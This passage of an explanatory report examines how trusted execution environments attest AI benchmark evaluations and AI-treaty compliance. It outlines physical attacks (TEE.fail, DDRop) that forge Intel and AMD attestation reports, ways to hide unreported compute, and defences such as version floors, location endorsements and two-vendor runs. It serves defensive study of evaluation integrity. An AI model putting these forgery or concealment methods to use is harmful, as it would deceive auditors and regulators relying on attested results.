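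TEE.fail matters more to the invented operator, because it works on the DDR5 memory in current servers and on TDX. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the attack takes about 15 minutes. Chuang and colleagues used a stolen key to sign a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification with Intel's best status, "UpToDate". A forger who chose sensible measurements could pass all seven of the reader's checks. The researchers also presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, so a forged processor report also leaves the reader without proof that the processor and GPU are in the same computer. On AMD machines, they extracted keys belonging to a program inside a confidential VM, but not the attestation keys.

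*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that forges a measurement without stealing a key. The attackers replace the stored measurement of their own TDX machine with that of a trusted program, and the chip then signs the false value. This worked in both TDX's default mode and its stronger optional mode. In the default mode only, they could also switch someone else's machine into debug mode, read its memory and restore it afterwards. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this is the first active attack of its kind on DDR5 memory. The effect on AMD machines is more limited.

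Intel and AMD have given nearly the same answer each time. Intel called WireTap and Battering RAM out of scope, declined to register a vulnerability, and suggested its stronger memory mode as extra protection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the DDR5 attack. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both state that AMD plans no fix. Both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. This is partly unavoidable, since Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in existing chips. AMD has made at least one exception, announcing fixes in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* for a different physical attack that it could address in firmware.

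### Where the machine stands

A customer who rents a virtual machine controls neither the host's software nor the building, so it cannot carry out any of these attacks without the cloud provider's help. A customer who rents a whole physical server controls more of the software and might be able to exploit a flaw like StackWarp on an unpatched machine. An operator with a server in its own office can carry out all of the attacks. De Meulemeester and colleagues have published their designs, so such an operator could sign almost any score with $159 in parts and some skilled work.

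If the operator can open the machine, an attestation report is only moderate evidence, because the operator is the party whose figures the reader is trying to check. The report will stop casual tampering and honest mistakes, but a determined cheat can get around it.

Physically tampering with a machine in a large provider's data centre is difficult. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's sites. To fit an interposer there, an attacker would need several people to get the equipment in, install it on a running machine and keep quiet. The author worries more about governments, which can order a provider to hand over data and forbid it to tell the customer. US officials issued more than 11,000 national security letters,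 which come with such a gag, in 2023. Such orders are a concern if the evaluation questions are about weapons, but a government seems unlikely to secretly order a provider to raise a benchmark score.

An attestation report doesn't normally show where the machine is. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential VMs, and the Ritual author points out that anyone with a suitable server could run it in a basement. The TDX report would look exactly like one from a Google data centre. AWS and Azure do vouch for the location by signing their reports, and Google does so by signing the tokens it issues for Confidential Space. An operator that uses Intel's verifier with Confidential Space, to depend less on Google, should therefore also save Google's token as evidence of the machine's location.

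Nitro is stronger in this respect than in those discussed earlier. An operator cannot produce a Nitro report by physically tampering with its own server, so for a reader who distrusts only the operator, the report also proves where the code ran.

### Version floors, proof of location and a second chip maker

A version floor, the oldest firmware that a verifier accepts, costs nothing and protects against flaws that the makers have fixed, such as StackWarp and Fabricked. For the physical attack that AMD chose to fix, AMD lists a "platform info bit" next to each fixed version, which presumably lets a verifier confirm that the machine has the fix. Floors don't protect against interposers, because there is no fixed version to require.

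Proof of location deals with interposers indirectly, by having someone vouch for the building. Sakurai compares several schemes and adds one, TEE Anchor, in which an organisation signs the permanent ID of each processor it controls. The verifier checks that the ID in the attestation report is on a signed certificate. The evidence for a stolen key also includes the processor's ID, so an attacker can't use a key from a basement machine to imitate one in the data centre.

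| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a cloud provider that has registered with it | SEV-SNP only, and apparently closed to other organisations |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX only |
| Data center execution assurance | The cloud provider, through a separate security chip or a virtual one | Adds 300 to 550 milliseconds and any flaws of the security chip |
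| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Members who inspect the hardware | Costly for each machine, and additions need a majority vote |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | A prototype, with its Arm support tested only in emulation |

The third scheme comes from *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper that shares its name with the alliance in the fourth row. Sakurai works for a company with its own confidential computing laboratory and naturally prefers TEE Anchor, which adds about five milliseconds. Speed doesn't matter for an evaluation that produces one report, but the signer's identity does. An operator that vouched for its own server would prove that the machine is held by the party that might tamper with it. A reader should accept an endorsement only from an organisation that has no stake in the score and guards its buildings well. Even then, the signature identifies who manages the machine, and the reader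 has to take that organisation's word that nobody opened it.

The third response is to run the evaluation on hardware from two chip makers. The Ritual author argues that when several operators run the same computation, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result, whereas any dishonest operator can leak a secret they all hold. The same reasoning applies to chip makers.

Suppose an Intel machine and an AMD machine each have a 5% chance of being compromised, independently. An attacker must compromise both to forge a result that both confirm, and the probability of that is 0.05², or 0.25%. Compromising either machine is enough to steal the questions, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%. Compared with using one machine, using both makes a forged score twenty times less likely but a leak almost twice as likely.

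It is doubtful that the two machines are independent, because TEE.fail and DDRop affect both makers' hardware. An attacker with access to both machines would need little new equipment to attack the second, so the machines should be in different companies' data centres.

For the invented operator, a second machine works best for sampling and scoring, where the results must match exactly. The model's replies vary from run to run, so the second machine would have to put the 200 questions to the vendor again, and its score should be within a few points of the first. Doubling the queries costs little for a public corpus. With secret questions, one well-located machine is the better choice, because the operator can remeasure a doubtful score but can't undo a leak.

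### MIRI's analysis of treaties between rivals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, has studied how rival states could check each other's compliance with an agreement to limit AI development. It is much more sceptical of TEEs than a commercial auditor would be.

In the working paper on treaty verification, Cankaya assumes that each side is a government working with all of its domestic companies and has the best hacking abilities in the world. He wants to avoid relying on a single chain of trust, and gives TEEs as a prominent example of security that depends on the supply chain. Neither side could expect commercial chip makers to resist a foreign government, or even their own. He therefore treats a chip as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the side relying on it made and assembled it at home.

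Cankaya's alternative is to record traffic inside the data centre with very simple devices, each built from several processors that come from different supply chains and check one another's results. Guards, cameras and sensors protect the equipment. This is a stricter version of using two makers' hardware, and it avoids part of the secrecy problem by keeping the confidential data inside the monitored building. Cankaya accepts that the system needn't be perfect, because a state that wants to cheat secretly has to stay hidden every time, so several imperfect checks can still deter it.

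Gloria Z, who wrote as a fellow in MIRI's technical governance programme but not on its behalf, is more hopeful about TEEs. She thinks many of the known attacks are fixable and that commercial demand for private AI will pay for much of the work. She thinks the hardest problem is that chip makers can sign false reports, which CENSUS noted in Intel's case. It is hard because outsiders can't inspect how Intel, AMD or NVIDIA handle their keys. She recommends chips with open designs, several of which already exist for small security components.

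She also points out that an attested machine can run a second virtual machine that doesn't appear in the first one's report. In her example, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second. If 1% of that capacity goes unreported, it can perform 10^24 operations, a threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 100 days.

Most of this pessimism depends on conditions that an ordinary audit doesn't share. A party inspected under a treaty owns its data centre and can prepare its machines in advance, while the hypothetical operator rents a virtual machine in a building it can't enter. A government might compel a chip maker to sign a false report, but a company that wants 75% on a benchmark instead of 70% can't, and few chip makers would risk their reputation to help it. A treaty inspector also has to account for almost every chip, but the reader of an evaluation wants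 to know about only one score, although any runs the operator discarded raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

Gloria Z's warnings about incomplete measurements and unreproducible builds still apply, because exploiting those faults takes no special power. The rest of the analysis also applies when a model vendor tests a dangerous model in its own data centre, on chips it designed, and the result determines whether it may release the model. That vendor has physical access and much to gain, so it resembles the states in Cankaya's paper much more than it resembles an operator with a rented machine.
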